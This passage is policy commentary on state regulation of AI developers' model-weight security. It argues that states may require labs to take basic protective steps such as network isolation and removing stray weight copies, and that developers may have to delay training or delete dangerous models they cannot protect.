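Developers don't yet have all the security that a private company can manage, which weakens the argument for leaving the problem to the federal government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Developers can isolate networks, remove spare copies of weights and take weights off laptops without access to classified information. They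 would have to do this anyway before federal help could get them to level 5, so a state that requires these steps now isn't obstructing a later national program.

Constitutional limits leave states room to impose such duties, at least until Congress decides otherwise. But a state judging how dangerous a stored model is shouldn't assume that these duties will be enough to protect it. A level 3 certificate doesn't make a model safe to keep if the model could help specialists build a weapon worse than any they have now and its developer admits that it can't keep foreign governments out. The developer may have to delay training such a model until it can protect the weights, or delete the weights if they already exist.
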